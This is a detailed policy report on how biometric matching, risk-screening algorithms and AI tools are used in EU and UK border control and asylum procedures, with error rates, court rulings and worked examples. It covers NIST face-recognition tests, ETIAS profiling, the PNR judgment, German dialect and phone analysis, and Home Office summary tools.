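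For its one-to-many test by demographic group, NIST built a database of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults. It searched this database with 858,098 better photographs of 654,431 people, of the kind submitted with visa applications. It grouped people by sex and by four regions of birth: East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its data do not include. For each algorithm, it set a single match threshold for everyone, so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database returned someone else's photograph.

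The gaps between groups depended heavily on the algorithm. With one algorithm, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Some of the difference comes from the test database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so the software had more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. NIST therefore also estimated how often each algorithm would confuse two people from the same group, regardless of the group's size. By that measure, one algorithm confused West African women about four times as often as Eastern European women, and another did so about 60 times as often.

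False match rates also vary with age. In a one-to-one test of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, false matches occurred in about one in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two types of error to different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, which suffers if the camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very short traveller. Better equipment and more careful staff can prevent many of these errors. The rate of false matches varies between groups even when the photographs are excellent. Training an algorithm on too few faces from one group can cause this variation.

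These results apply only partly to the EU databases. Idemia and Sopra Steria won the contract for the EU's matching service, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. Algorithms vary so much that nobody can infer the service's error rates from another company's. Border officers also search the EES with fingerprints, sometimes combined with a facial image, but never with a facial image alone. In verification, a high false match rate mainly helps impostors who borrow a lookalike's passport and does not directly harm honest travellers.

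Differences in face recognition accuracy between groups therefore matter most in two situations. Police investigating terrorism or serious crime may search the EES by face alone, and the system can return up to 400 possible matches. Eurodac uses faces when fingerprints are unusable, which exposes asylum seekers with damaged fingertips to the same differences in accuracy.

### Children, old photographs and worn fingers

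Faces change with age, especially when people are young. NIST tested how this affects face recognition by running 3.8 million searches of a database of 1.6 million photographs of air travellers. An algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Grother reports that some other algorithms did much better with teenagers, and that people aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise.

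The youngest people in NIST's test were about 12 in their first photograph, so the test offers no direct evidence on the six-year-olds in Eurodac. Those children's faces will presumably change even more while their records are in use.

Fingerprints also have weaknesses. In *How to do it right*, Abomhara, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues (2022) review research that found wrong matches more likely when the two samples were taken more than five years apart. They add that manual work can damage fingertips, and they cite a British study in which 0.62 per cent of disabled participants could not register a face, a fingerprint or an iris.

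The EES rules cover poor-quality fingerprints. Officers should make up to three attempts, and if the quality is still too low, the system stores the prints with a flag so that officers can take new ones at the next crossing. Border officers may use the poor prints to verify the traveller's identity but may not search against them. Police may search against them, but the system must notify them that any match needs further checks. People with worn fingertips, such as bricklayers, are therefore more exposed to false matches in criminal investigations than at the border.

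### When the match is right and the record is wrong

Many errors have nothing to do with the matching algorithm. According to VisasNews, the Commission acknowledged during the EES launch that some countries had trouble with kiosks and with registering biometric data properly. *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures* (Forti, 2024) lists other long-standing problems in EU databases, including spelling mistakes, names that officials transliterated wrongly into the Latin alphabet, false birth certificates and staff with too little training. Even in NIST's test database, about 1,000 people had photographs under both sexes, because of typing errors or changes in the sex they reported.

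Officers can also attach a record to the wrong person, which a more accurate algorithm would not prevent. Suppose an officer saves one woman's fingerprints in another's EES file. On the second woman's next visit, the software correctly finds that her fingerprints do not match the file. The EES rules allow officers to replace stored biometrics only after a successful biometric check, so if the file's facial image is also wrong, she needs a formal correction. If the first woman returns on a new passport, a search may correctly find her fingerprints but show the officer the second woman's travel history.

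### What a mistake costs

For a short-stay visitor, a failed verification usually means a delay while an officer takes over. A false match with an overstayer's file is worse, because she has to explain someone else's travel history at the counter and may miss a connecting flight. But she is there in person, with a passport and usually a return ticket, and an officer can compare her with the photograph in the file.

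When a visa applicant is falsely matched to another person, the consular officer may attribute that person's refusal to the applicant or conclude that she has used two names. She may be at home at the time, unable to point out the mistake immediately. If she gets the visa and her fingerprints then fail to match at the airport, she looks like an impostor.

People can also benefit when the software fails to find them. NIST gives the example of an applicant who was refused a visa and applies again under a new name. If the search misses the old record, the applicant may get the visa, and the error harms the government.

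Asylum seekers have the most to lose from errors. A false hit in Eurodac can wrongly show that someone claimed asylum in another country, and officials may then ask that country to take him. If he denies the claim, they may decide that he is lying, which can damage the rest of his case. A mistyped birth date could register a 17-year-old as an adult and deprive him of the protections that minors receive. Asylum seekers often have no passport to prove that a record is wrong. Forti also warns of automation bias, officials' tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

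### Are human officers any better?

One fair argument for biometrics is that people are poor at recognising strangers. Officers must cope with old photographs, bad light and make-up, and Abomhara and colleagues note that officers' attention falls during a shift. In an experiment published in 2018, Phillips and colleagues asked groups including students, fingerprint experts, forensic face examiners and "super-recognisers" (people with an unusual talent for faces) to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The face specialists and super-recognisers did about equally well as groups, but individual scores varied widely within every group. Grother, who summarises the experiment, concludes that software is now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained, short of time or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population.

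This is a good argument for letting a machine compare a traveller with a passport photograph. But it weakens the usual assurance that a human will check the results of a database search, because the officer has to judge faces that software has picked from millions for their resemblance to the person being searched for. White and colleagues tested this task in 2015 with lists of eight candidates. In the results Grother presents, when the right person was not on the list, participants rejected all eight candidates 72 per cent of the time and chose a stranger the other 28 per cent.

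Reviewers do have some advantages over the software. They can look at fingerprints, travel dates and other evidence, and Grother thinks they may be better at telling twins apart or noticing a small feature that rules out a match. They need clear images and enough time for this, and an officer with a long queue may not have that time.

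## How does software assess the risk a traveller poses?

Officials use biometric matching to help establish who a traveller is, and risk screening to try to predict whether the traveller will, for example, overstay or commit a crime. The EU's main system for risk screening, ETIAS, will screen visitors who need no visa. It has never processed a real application, so nobody can yet measure how well it works. But its rules are already law, and governments have used similar software on airline passengers and visa applicants for years.

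### An ETIAS application, step by step

Suppose a 26-year-old waiter from Tirana wants to spend a week in Rome. Albanians need no visa for a short stay, so at present he buys a ticket and meets a border guard when he lands. Once ETIAS starts, he will have to fill in an online form before he travels. It asks for his passport details, address, level of education and occupation, and whether he has criminal convictions, has stayed in a conflict zone or has ever been ordered to leave a country.

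The central system searches for the traveller in the EU databases and in the records of Europol and Interpol. It also searches the ETIAS watchlist, which lists people whom authorities suspect of having committed terrorism or other serious crime, or expect to do so. It then compares the traveller's answers with the screening rules. The database and watchlist searches can only find people an authority already knows about, but the screening rules also pick out unknown people who resemble a group that the authorities consider risky.

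If nothing matches, the system approves the waiter's application automatically. According to Frontex's *ETIAS/EES*, about 97 per cent of applications are expected to be approved this way, most of them within minutes. The other 3 per cent will go to the ETIAS Central Unit, which Frontex runs around the clock. Its staff check whether each hit is genuine, for example whether the man on the watchlist is the waiter or someone with the same name. If the hit is false, they release the application. Otherwise they pass it to one of 30 national units. A hit on a screening rule normally goes to the unit of the country he plans to visit first, in this case Italy.

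The Italian officials can ask him for more information and consult other countries or Europol. They must assess his case individually and cannot refuse him just because he fits a screening rule. According to *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the law that created ETIAS, an authorisation means that officials have found no factual indications or reasonable grounds to consider him a risk. A border guard in Rome can still turn him away. If he has no authorisation, the airline must refuse to let him board.

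He does not have to apply yet. Travel Extra reported the postponement in August and said that eu-LISA's management board would discuss a new plan in September. In mid-October, Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that ETIAS was unlikely to start before 2027. By then, Frontex and travel industry bodies had found more than 150 fraudulent or misleading websites aimed at people who wanted to apply.

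### Where the risk indicators come from

The law describes the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, the chapter that governs them, divides the work between two bodies. The European Commission defines the risks, using statistics and evidence from member states, and must review the specific risks at least every six months. The Central Unit then turns each risk into indicators, which combine some of the following details:

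- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education
- job group

A hypothetical indicator might cover men aged 18 to 30 who live in Tirana and work in catering. The waiter would fit it whatever his own plans were.

Much of the evidence comes from earlier border decisions. The Commission looks for "abnormal rates" of overstaying and refusal of entry in the EES, and of refused applications in ETIAS. It also looks for correlations between what people write on the form and what later happens to them. Health bodies supply information on epidemics.

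Refusals are a poor measure of risk because they depend partly on whom guards choose to question. Suppose two groups each send 100,000 visitors, and 1,000 people in each group cannot justify their trip. Guards question a random 10 per cent of the first group and a random 40 per cent of the second. They will refuse about 100 people from the first group and 400 from the second. The second group appears four times as risky, although the risk is the same. If these figures lead to a screening rule against the second group, more of its applications will go to manual review, officials will refuse more of them, and those refusals will enter the next round of statistics.

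Overstay figures are less vulnerable to this because the EES counts every visitor's days, including those of people no guard suspected. This is an advantage over national systems that learn only from refusals, but it depends on complete records. If guards at a busy land crossing fail to record exits, the nationalities that use that crossing will appear to overstay more often.

Officials also never find out whether a refusal was right, because an applicant whom ETIAS refuses cannot travel and so cannot overstay. They could get better evidence by approving a random sample of the people whom a rule flags and counting how many leave on time. Governments might accept that for a rule about overstaying, but they would be unlikely to accept it for one about terrorism.

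The law requires the Central Unit to evaluate its indicators before and after use. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which advises on the indicators, discussed these evaluations in Warsaw in April, according to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* lists the board's five members, including Frontex's fundamental rights officer and representatives of the EU's data protection bodies. The board can make recommendations but cannot block a rule.

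### Nationality and city as proxies

An indicator may never be based on sex or age alone, or on information that reveals traits such as race, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. But the law expressly allows indicators to use nationality and city of residence, which can reveal much of the same information.

The Guidance Board's first guidance note is about discrimination. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026), the note includes nationality and country and city of residence among its examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for colour, race or ethnic origin. The note gives the example of Detroit, where about 80 per cent of the population is African American. A rule that flagged people from Detroit would mostly flag Black Americans, even though the form has no question about race.

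This advice is hard to reconcile with a law that explicitly permits the use of the same details. The Board probably objects only to uses of nationality or city that would single out an ethnic group, which the Central Unit could check only by estimating the ethnic makeup of each country or city. Even on that reading, the advice would rule out many obvious indicators. The waiter's nationality, for example, is a close proxy for Albanian ethnicity.

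### Why most flagged people are harmless

Suppose 10 million people apply in a year and 100 of them are planning a serious attack or other grave crime. Suppose also that the software flags 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants and only 1 per cent of the rest, which is far better than any real system is likely to do.

It will flag 90 dangerous people and 99,999 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore 90 in 100,089, or about one in 1,100. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are real cases, *d* the share of those whom the software detects and *f* the share of harmless people it flags, then:

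share of flagged people who are real cases = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on how common the risk is:

| Real cases per 10 million applicants | False-alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |

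The last row could describe overstaying, if one visitor in 100 overstayed. Profiling is therefore much more promising for common risks than for rare ones. But even for a common risk, software is very unlikely to detect 90 per cent of cases using little more than an applicant's age, sex, home, education and type of job. ETIAS will probably catch dangerous people mainly through the databases and the watchlist, when some authority already knows about them.

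European police use a comparable system to screen passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines send. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted that at least five out of six people it flagged in 2018 and 2019 proved to be false positives when staff reviewed them.

The software was wrong about five-sixths of the passengers it flagged, not five-sixths of all passengers. With one correct hit in six, PNR screening did much better than the first row of the table. To match it while catching the same 90 dangerous people, the imagined software could flag only 450 harmless applicants out of 10 million.

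PNR screening may appear to do better because its figures combine profiling with searches for people who are already wanted, so they don't show how well profiling worked on its own. Hits passed review if staff thought them worth pursuing, which is a much lower standard than proof that the passenger had done anything wrong.

### What the Court allowed

The Court cited those figures in *Ligue des droits humains*, a challenge to Belgium's PNR law by a Belgian human rights group of that name. The group argued that the underlying EU directive violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The judges agreed that the interference with those rights was serious, since the directive subjects everyone who flies into or out of the EU to surveillance, whether or not they are suspected of anything. They still upheld the directive by interpreting it much more narrowly than its text required.

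The Court reasoned that the false positives limited the system's usefulness but did not make it useless, because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk. Its suitability therefore depended on proper human review. Staff must check every hit individually for mistakes and discrimination, using clear and objective criteria. They may pass a name to other authorities only if they still have a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime after the review.

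The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, staff cannot review the hit properly and the passenger may be unable to challenge it in court.

The criteria must also be specific enough to target people who might reasonably be suspected, and must take account of facts in the passenger's favour. A criterion may not put people of a particular ethnic origin or religion at a disadvantage, even if its wording is neutral. The judges suggested that police units look instead at how people prepare for and make their journeys.

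In *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, Kuşkonmaz (2023) reads this as a de facto ban on machine learning. That reading may be too broad. A developer could train a model on past cases, freeze it, and have officials approve every later change, so that the model would not rewrite its own criteria. But the Court's other objection would apply if the model were too complex for anyone to explain its hits, so in practice only fairly simple models would be legally safe.

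### Does the ruling reach ETIAS?

Timo Zandstra and Evelien Brouwer argued within days of the judgment that it did. In *Fundamental Rights at the Digital Border* (2022), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, they point out that ETIAS also collects data from everyone in a very large group without any sign that a particular person is dangerous. It keeps approved travellers' data for three years, whereas the Court would not let police units keep the PNR data of passengers who raised no suspicion beyond six months. They also criticise the Commission for proposing the system without assessing its effects on fundamental rights.

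The main counterargument is that the Court was interpreting a different law. PNR screening is a police measure against terrorism and serious crime, and it covers EU citizens too. ETIAS helps governments decide whether to admit foreigners, who usually have no right to enter. Kuşkonmaz explains that the Court gave weight to states' sovereignty over their borders in an earlier opinion on sending PNR data to Canada. Keeping an ETIAS file for three years also makes practical sense, because the authorisation can remain valid for that long.

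These differences probably matter more for data retention than for the screening rules. The Court based its objection to opaque software partly on the right to an effective remedy, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees to foreigners. It would also be odd to let officials use an unexplainable program to keep someone off a plane in Tirana if they couldn't use it to have police stop him on arrival in Rome.

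The Court's preference for criteria based on conduct is an even bigger problem for ETIAS, because its permitted indicators describe who applicants are and where they live, but not how they planned the trip. If the Court applies the same standard to ETIAS, Frontex may have few useful indicators left.

It is unclear whether ETIAS will use AI. Frontex told researchers that its screening rules were better described as "filtering queries" than as algorithms and involved no AI, although the law calls them an algorithm. But eu-LISA has said that ETIAS may use AI, and Statewatch reads a report by the agency as allowing AI tools to handle the entire process of classifying someone as a risk. That would conflict with the national units' duty to assess each case individually. Zandstra and Brouwer worry more about AI tools that would only assist those units, because an official who starts from a risk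 flag may never assess the application independently.

### The pending case and the missing documents

The Ligue des droits humains has since challenged ETIAS too, by contesting the Belgian law that sets up the country's ETIAS national unit. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred one question to the Court of Justice in December 2025 (case C-846/25).

Under the ETIAS law, travellers are a security risk if they might threaten any member state's public policy, internal security or international relations. In *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Belgian judges ask whether this definition is too vague to satisfy the rule that authorities must collect personal data for a specified purpose. "International relations" is perhaps the vaguest term, since it could arguably cover a foreign journalist whose visit would annoy a friendly government.

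The group's own complaints went much further. Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), the Belgian judgment, records the group's arguments that ETIAS treats migration as a crime, asks for more data than a visa application does, and searches too much of Europol's data. The group also argued that because the screening rules involve AI, an applicant might never learn the criteria. The Belgian government replied that these were complaints about EU law, over which the Belgian court had no power.

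eucrim's *Case C-846/25* lists several of these complaints, including the one about AI, in its summary of the case. None of them appears in the question that the Belgian court referred. The Court of Justice could therefore strike down the definition of security risk without deciding whether ETIAS may use machine learning, or uphold it and leave the screening rules open to another challenge.

In a progress report published in March 2026, covering April to September 2025, Frontex itself warned of a growing risk that ETIAS would lack its data protection impact assessment, guidelines and privacy notices. It blamed "the persistence of legal uncertainty" on the Commission, which had not delivered legal guidance due in 2024. Statewatch asked the Commission whether it had since done so and got no reply. The postponement gives Frontex and the Commission time to finish these documents before the first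 application arrives.

### What visa scoring has shown

The EU plans similar profiling for people who do need visas. A 2021 law provides for screening rules in VIS, whose indicators can also include the purpose of the trip and the country of destination. The rules would flag applicants for closer examination but would not approve anyone automatically, because a consular officer already examines every visa application.

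From 2015, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, the Home Office, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Nationality affected the rating, and officials kept a secret list of nationalities they considered suspect. Red applications took longer to process, and officers refused them more often.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. They also described a feedback loop in which refusals helped put a nationality on the list, being listed led to closer scrutiny and more refusals, and those refusals helped keep it there. In August 2020 the Home Office stopped using the tool before a judge could rule. It did not accept the allegations, but promised a redesign and in the meantime sorted applications without using nationality.

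The Dutch foreign ministry has also profiled applicants for short-stay visas since 2015. The newspaper NRC and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports revealed in April 2023 that the ministry's system used nationality, sex and age, and sent people with high scores for more intensive checks. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) reported that the Dutch data protection authority had questioned whether the profiling was proportionate and whether it discriminated.

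Neither case proves that the software caused wrongful refusals. Officers might refuse more red applications because the tool had correctly identified the weak ones, or because the colour made them suspicious. To find out which, a ministry would have to give the same applications to officers who could not see the rating. The British case does show that the feedback problem is a practical concern, and that a government can use nationality in this way for years before the people affected find out.

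### The case for screening

Officials have to choose whom to check, with or without software. A guard who has a minute for each passenger relies on experience and instinct, and may be prejudiced without realising it. A written rule applies to every applicant in the same way, and an auditor can count the people it flags. Auditing the hunches of thousands of guards is much harder. If the forecast of 97 per cent is right, most people will hardly notice the check. The few whom officials refuse will at least find out before paying for a flight, if they apply early enough.

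There is also a political argument for the online form. Governments that feel they know too little about visa-free visitors could require visas instead, which would burden the waiter far more.

Consistency is the best of these arguments, but it also makes a bad rule more dangerous. A biased indicator would affect applicants to all 30 countries at once, far more people than a prejudiced guard meets in one queue. The advantage therefore depends on whether outsiders can inspect the rules and their results. The Guidance Board's members can inspect some of this. However, the Court did not require police units to show passengers the PNR criteria during the administrative procedure, and governments will probably want the same secrecy for ETIAS.

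## What do automated tools do in asylum and removal cases?

Asylum offices also use software on people who have already arrived, mostly to check what they say about their origins or to reduce paperwork. The tools described here give a caseworker a percentage, a summary or a highlighted passage to read before an interview or a decision. None of them formally decides a case, so their effect depends largely on how the caseworker interprets the output.

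The German tools mostly check applicants' statements, while the British ones condense documents.

| Tool | Input | Processing | Output | Use in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect recognition (Germany) | About two minutes of speech | Compares the recording with models of Arabic dialects, Dari and Farsi | A probability for each | Suggests questions about origin |
| Name analysis (Germany) | An Arabic name | Converts it to Latin letters and compares it with about a billion names | A standard spelling and likely countries | Suggests questions about origin |
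| Phone analysis (Germany) | Data copied from a phone | Counts countries, languages and locations | A report without the messages themselves | Evidence of identity, if a lawyer in the office releases it |
| Security alerts (Germany) | The interview record | Searches for keywords, then classifies the text around them | Highlighted passages | Caseworker decides whether to report them |
| Interview summaries (UK) | The interview transcript | A language model extracts and rewrites the main points | A short summary | Reminds the caseworker of the claim |
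| Policy search (UK) | A question about a country | A language model searches official country notes | An answer with references | Research for the interview and decision |

### Dialects and names in Germany

The Sudanese man whom Italian officers registered in Sicily might travel on to Germany and apply for asylum there without a passport. In 2024, 49.9 per cent of asylum seekers in Germany had no recognised identity papers, according to the Left party's members of parliament, whose question appears in the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026). Among people without papers whose cases the asylum office examined on their substance, 52.2 per cent received protection.

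The *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, an internal instruction published by the German transparency group FragDenStaat, lets officials ask such applicants for a speech sample by telephone. The man describes a picture, and the software estimates how likely it is that he is speaking Maghrebi, Iraqi, Gulf, Egyptian or Levantine Arabic, Dari or Farsi. Sudanese Arabic is not on the list, so the report should read "other dialect", which would tell the caseworker very little. If the software mistakes his speech for Egyptian, he will have to explain the error at his interview.

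In November 2023 the German federal government answered parliamentary questions about these tools in *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, putting the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 87 per cent, up from 80 per cent in 2017. Human experts may do worse. A researcher attached to the project, cited in Mrkaja's *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025), gave figures of 86 per cent for the software and just under 77 per cent for experts.

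Officials used the dialect tool 22,947 times in the first half of 2023. The result supported the applicant's account in 81 per cent of cases and did not in 19 per cent. Combined with the recognition rate, these figures give a rough estimate of how many unfavourable results concern honest people. If the software misplaces 13 per cent of applicants who tell the truth and contradicts everyone who lies, 190 unfavourable results among 1,000 applicants would mean that about 931 were honest and 69 lied. The software would contradict 121 of the honest applicants and all 69 liars, so nearly two-thirds of the unfavourable results would be wrong.

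The true share could be higher or lower, since staff recorded the results by hand and a test set may be easier to classify than speech recorded by telephone in a busy office. But an unfavourable result is clearly weak evidence that someone lied. The government calls it one hint among many. Officials can commission a separate language report if serious doubts remain after the interview, but nobody counts how often they do.

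Even when the tool identifies a dialect correctly, the result may not show where someone comes from. Mrkaja reports an asylum official's example of Daraa, a Syrian city near the Jordanian border, where people on both sides of the border speak the same dialect. At the time, nationality could decide the claim, because Syrians received refugee status and Germany treated Jordan as safe. Mark Liberman, the linguist whose consortium supplied much of the training data, told Mrkaja that dialects have no sharp boundaries and that people often mix them. He said he would want a well-documented evaluation before he trusted the tool.

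The name software spells Arabic names consistently in Latin letters, which prevents some of the database errors described earlier. Its guesses about origin are much less useful. Officials ran it 16,654 times in the first half of 2023. It supported the applicant's account in 24 per cent of cases, failed to support it in 27 per cent and gave no verifiable hint in the other 49 per cent. When it did give a hint, it failed to support the applicant more than half the time. The dialect results make it hard to believe that so many applicants were lying, so the guesses seem close to worthless. The government would not explain how the software makes them, citing the developer's intellectual property.

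### Reading phones

An applicant without a valid passport must also hand over his phone if officials ask for it. The software copies text messages, emails and pictures where it can, but not video or audio. It produces a report listing the countries he calls and messages most, the languages he writes in, browser and location data, and account names. Caseworkers see only this report, and only after one of the office's lawyers has approved their request.

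Frequent calls to Khartoum would support the Sudanese man's account, but if he bought the phone in Libya a month before he sailed, it might contain almost nothing about Sudan.

Mrkaja reports that phone analysis gave no usable result in 73 per cent of cases in the first half of 2023. According to figures from 2022, it refuted the applicant's stated identity in about 3 per cent. The programme had cost €22 million by January 2025. The asylum office replies that catching liars is only one of its aims, and that a phone can help honest people without papers to prove their origin. That is a fair point in principle, but the analysis can't help many of these people if it usually finds nothing usable.

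Three asylum seekers went to court in 2021, supported by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that officials had acted unlawfully by reading phones without first considering less intrusive ways to establish identity. The court based its ruling on German law and did not decide whether the practice also violated EU data protection law.

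The office responded by having a lawyer review each case before officials ask for the phone's access codes. An expired passport, an identity card or a driving licence can now make the search unnecessary, but officials do not accept an interview, the most obvious alternative, as a substitute. The government argues that lawmakers wanted officials to read phones before the interview, so that one interview would be enough. The practice continued after the ruling, and officials produced 9,625 phone reports in the first half of 2023, compared with 6,486 in all of 2022. They also read 360 phones belonging to minors in those six months.

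Parliament later changed the law to separate copying a phone from analysing the copy. By January 2025, according to Mrkaja, officials were copying phones at registration and storing the data in case other methods failed. The federal data protection commissioner told her that such blanket copying, without a proportionality test, was unlawful. In June 2025 the Berlin law firm Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025) again urged the commissioner to prohibit it.

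Practice doesn't always match the rules. Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker, told Mrkaja that in 2019 an official connected his phone to a computer for about half an hour, even though he had presented his passport, visa and Syrian identity card. In Greece, officials and asylum seekers told her that police and coast guards routinely keep people's phones for days without explaining what they do with the data.

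### Searching interviews for threats

German asylum officials must report evidence of serious crime or terrorism to the security agencies, including evidence from victims and witnesses. Since 2022, software has helped them find this evidence. The software searches the interview record for keywords and extracts the sentence containing each one, usually with the two sentences before and after it. A small language model trained on about 50,000 anonymised extracts then classifies each passage as relevant or not.

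If the software flags a passage, the caseworker receives an email and sees the passage highlighted in the full record. The caseworker decides whether to report it, and a central unit checks the report before it goes further. The software does not receive the applicant's sex or country of origin as separate data, which is meant to limit bias, though the passage may reveal either.

Of the German tools, this one has the most cautious design but is also the hardest to evaluate. The office does not record an error rate or how many reports began with an alert, and no outside researchers study the system. According to Mrkaja, it has cost more than €33 million. Officials tell applicants that the security agencies may receive their statements, but do not tell them that software analyses those statements.

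Germany wants to go further. On 14 August 2026 the government sent its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. The draft law would let authorities train AI on applicants' personal data and analyse completed cases for patterns in decisions. They could also use software to compare a doubtful statement with public information on the internet. If an applicant claimed to have lived in Khartoum until 2023, for example, authorities could look for a public profile that placed him in Cairo. The draft requires concrete grounds for the doubt, excludes biometric data from the comparison and obliges staff to assess every result themselves.

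### Interview summaries in Britain

The transcript of a British asylum interview can fill 50 pages or more. The Home Office's summary tool condenses the transcript, and its policy search tool answers questions using the ministry's own notes on conditions in each country. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both tools and dates the full launch of the search tool to July 2025 and of the summary tool to April 2026. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* describes the summary tool as not yet in operational use, presumably because the answer predates the launch.

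The main evidence on performance is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers pilots between May and December 2024:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
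| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved amount to 32 per cent of the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts. Staff also checked a sample of decisions from each pilot and found similar quality with and without the tools.

The finding about harm is limited because technical specialists read all the summaries before caseworkers saw any, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The quality check compared ordinary casework with casework based on the remaining summaries, so it could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers now have no duty to check the output against the original transcript.

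The evaluation has other weaknesses, most of which the Home Office acknowledges. The pilots used offices that were available rather than representative, and caseworkers reported their own times. The pilots were also too small to test properly whether the tools affected some groups differently. Only 26 people answered the survey used for the analysis, so the finding critics often repeat, that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, reflects the answers of about six caseworkers.

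The 9 per cent figure may also be out of date, because language models have improved greatly since 2024 and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes with the same transcripts. Some problems would remain, though. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on English-language, Western material may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. The designers also left references to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages for its source.

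An omission from a summary is probably more dangerous than an invention. An attentive caseworker may notice a prison the applicant never named, but nothing on the page looks wrong if the summary leaves out her only mention of a threat from her brother-in-law. She cannot point out the omission either, because applicants do not see the summaries and, according to Alsherif and Deen, nobody tells them that the Home Office uses AI. EIN, a British immigration law network, reports that three barristers concluded in March 2026 that parts of this practice were probably unlawful, particularly the failure to inform applicants.

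### Disputed ages and removals

The Home Office also wants software to help estimate the ages of people who say they are children but cannot prove it. In July 2025 it announced further tests of facial age estimation, which it hoped to introduce during 2026 if the tests went well. Developers train such software on photographs of people of known age so that it can estimate the age of a new face.

Age-estimation programs are difficult to use here because the legal question is whether someone has turned 18. A program that was wrong by three years on average could easily estimate a 17-year-old's age as 20. The Home Office could treat as adults only those whose estimated age was well above 18, but more adults would then end up in accommodation for children. Exhaustion and years of outdoor work may also make a teenager look older than teenagers in the training data. Officers at the border already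 judge age partly by appearance, which is a poor method too, and outsiders can at least measure a program's errors.

Another British tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends cases to officials for enforcement action, such as removal. The charity Privacy International obtained documents about it and drew attention to it in 2024. The Home Office describes it as a rules-based system, without machine learning, that helps staff prioritise their work. IPIC does not decide whether someone has a right to stay, but it can affect whose case officials act on first.

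The EU's new return rules would let national officials gather more information about people facing removal. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted its position on a Return Regulation by 418 votes to 218, with 30 abstentions, according to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. The Parliament's summary says that authorities preparing a removal may search people, homes and "other relevant premises" with judicial or administrative authorisation, and may search and seize belongings, including electronic devices. If a person does not cooperate, states may cut benefits, withdraw a work permit, extend an entry ban or impose criminal or financial penalties.

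The Regulation does not require automated phone analysis, but a government that seizes thousands of phones to establish nationality will probably want software like the kind Germany already has for that purpose. The phone's owner is also worse off than at the start of an asylum case, because officials are now looking for evidence that will persuade another country to take him back.

After the vote, the Regulation still needed formal approval from the Council, where the member states' governments sit. According to *European Parliament approval of the Return Regulation* by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, some parts apply as soon as the law is published and the rest 12 months later. The search powers are not among the parts ECRE lists as applying immediately.

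### Do caseworkers follow the software?

Both governments answer most criticism by pointing out that a human makes the decision. In the Home Office pilot, researchers interviewed 11 users of the summary tool, and none felt that it had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, since people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Caseworkers also took 23 minutes less with the tool, although reading the summary and then the whole transcript as carefully as before should take longer. Some of the saving may come from finding passages faster, but some probably comes from reading less.

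The sociologist Stephan Scheel interviewed asylum officials in Germany anonymously. According to Mrkaja, he found that some deliberately used the results of phone analysis to intimidate applicants and draw them into contradictions. If the results are wrong, using them this way can do as much damage as deferring to them, because an applicant who panics and changes his story creates a real inconsistency.

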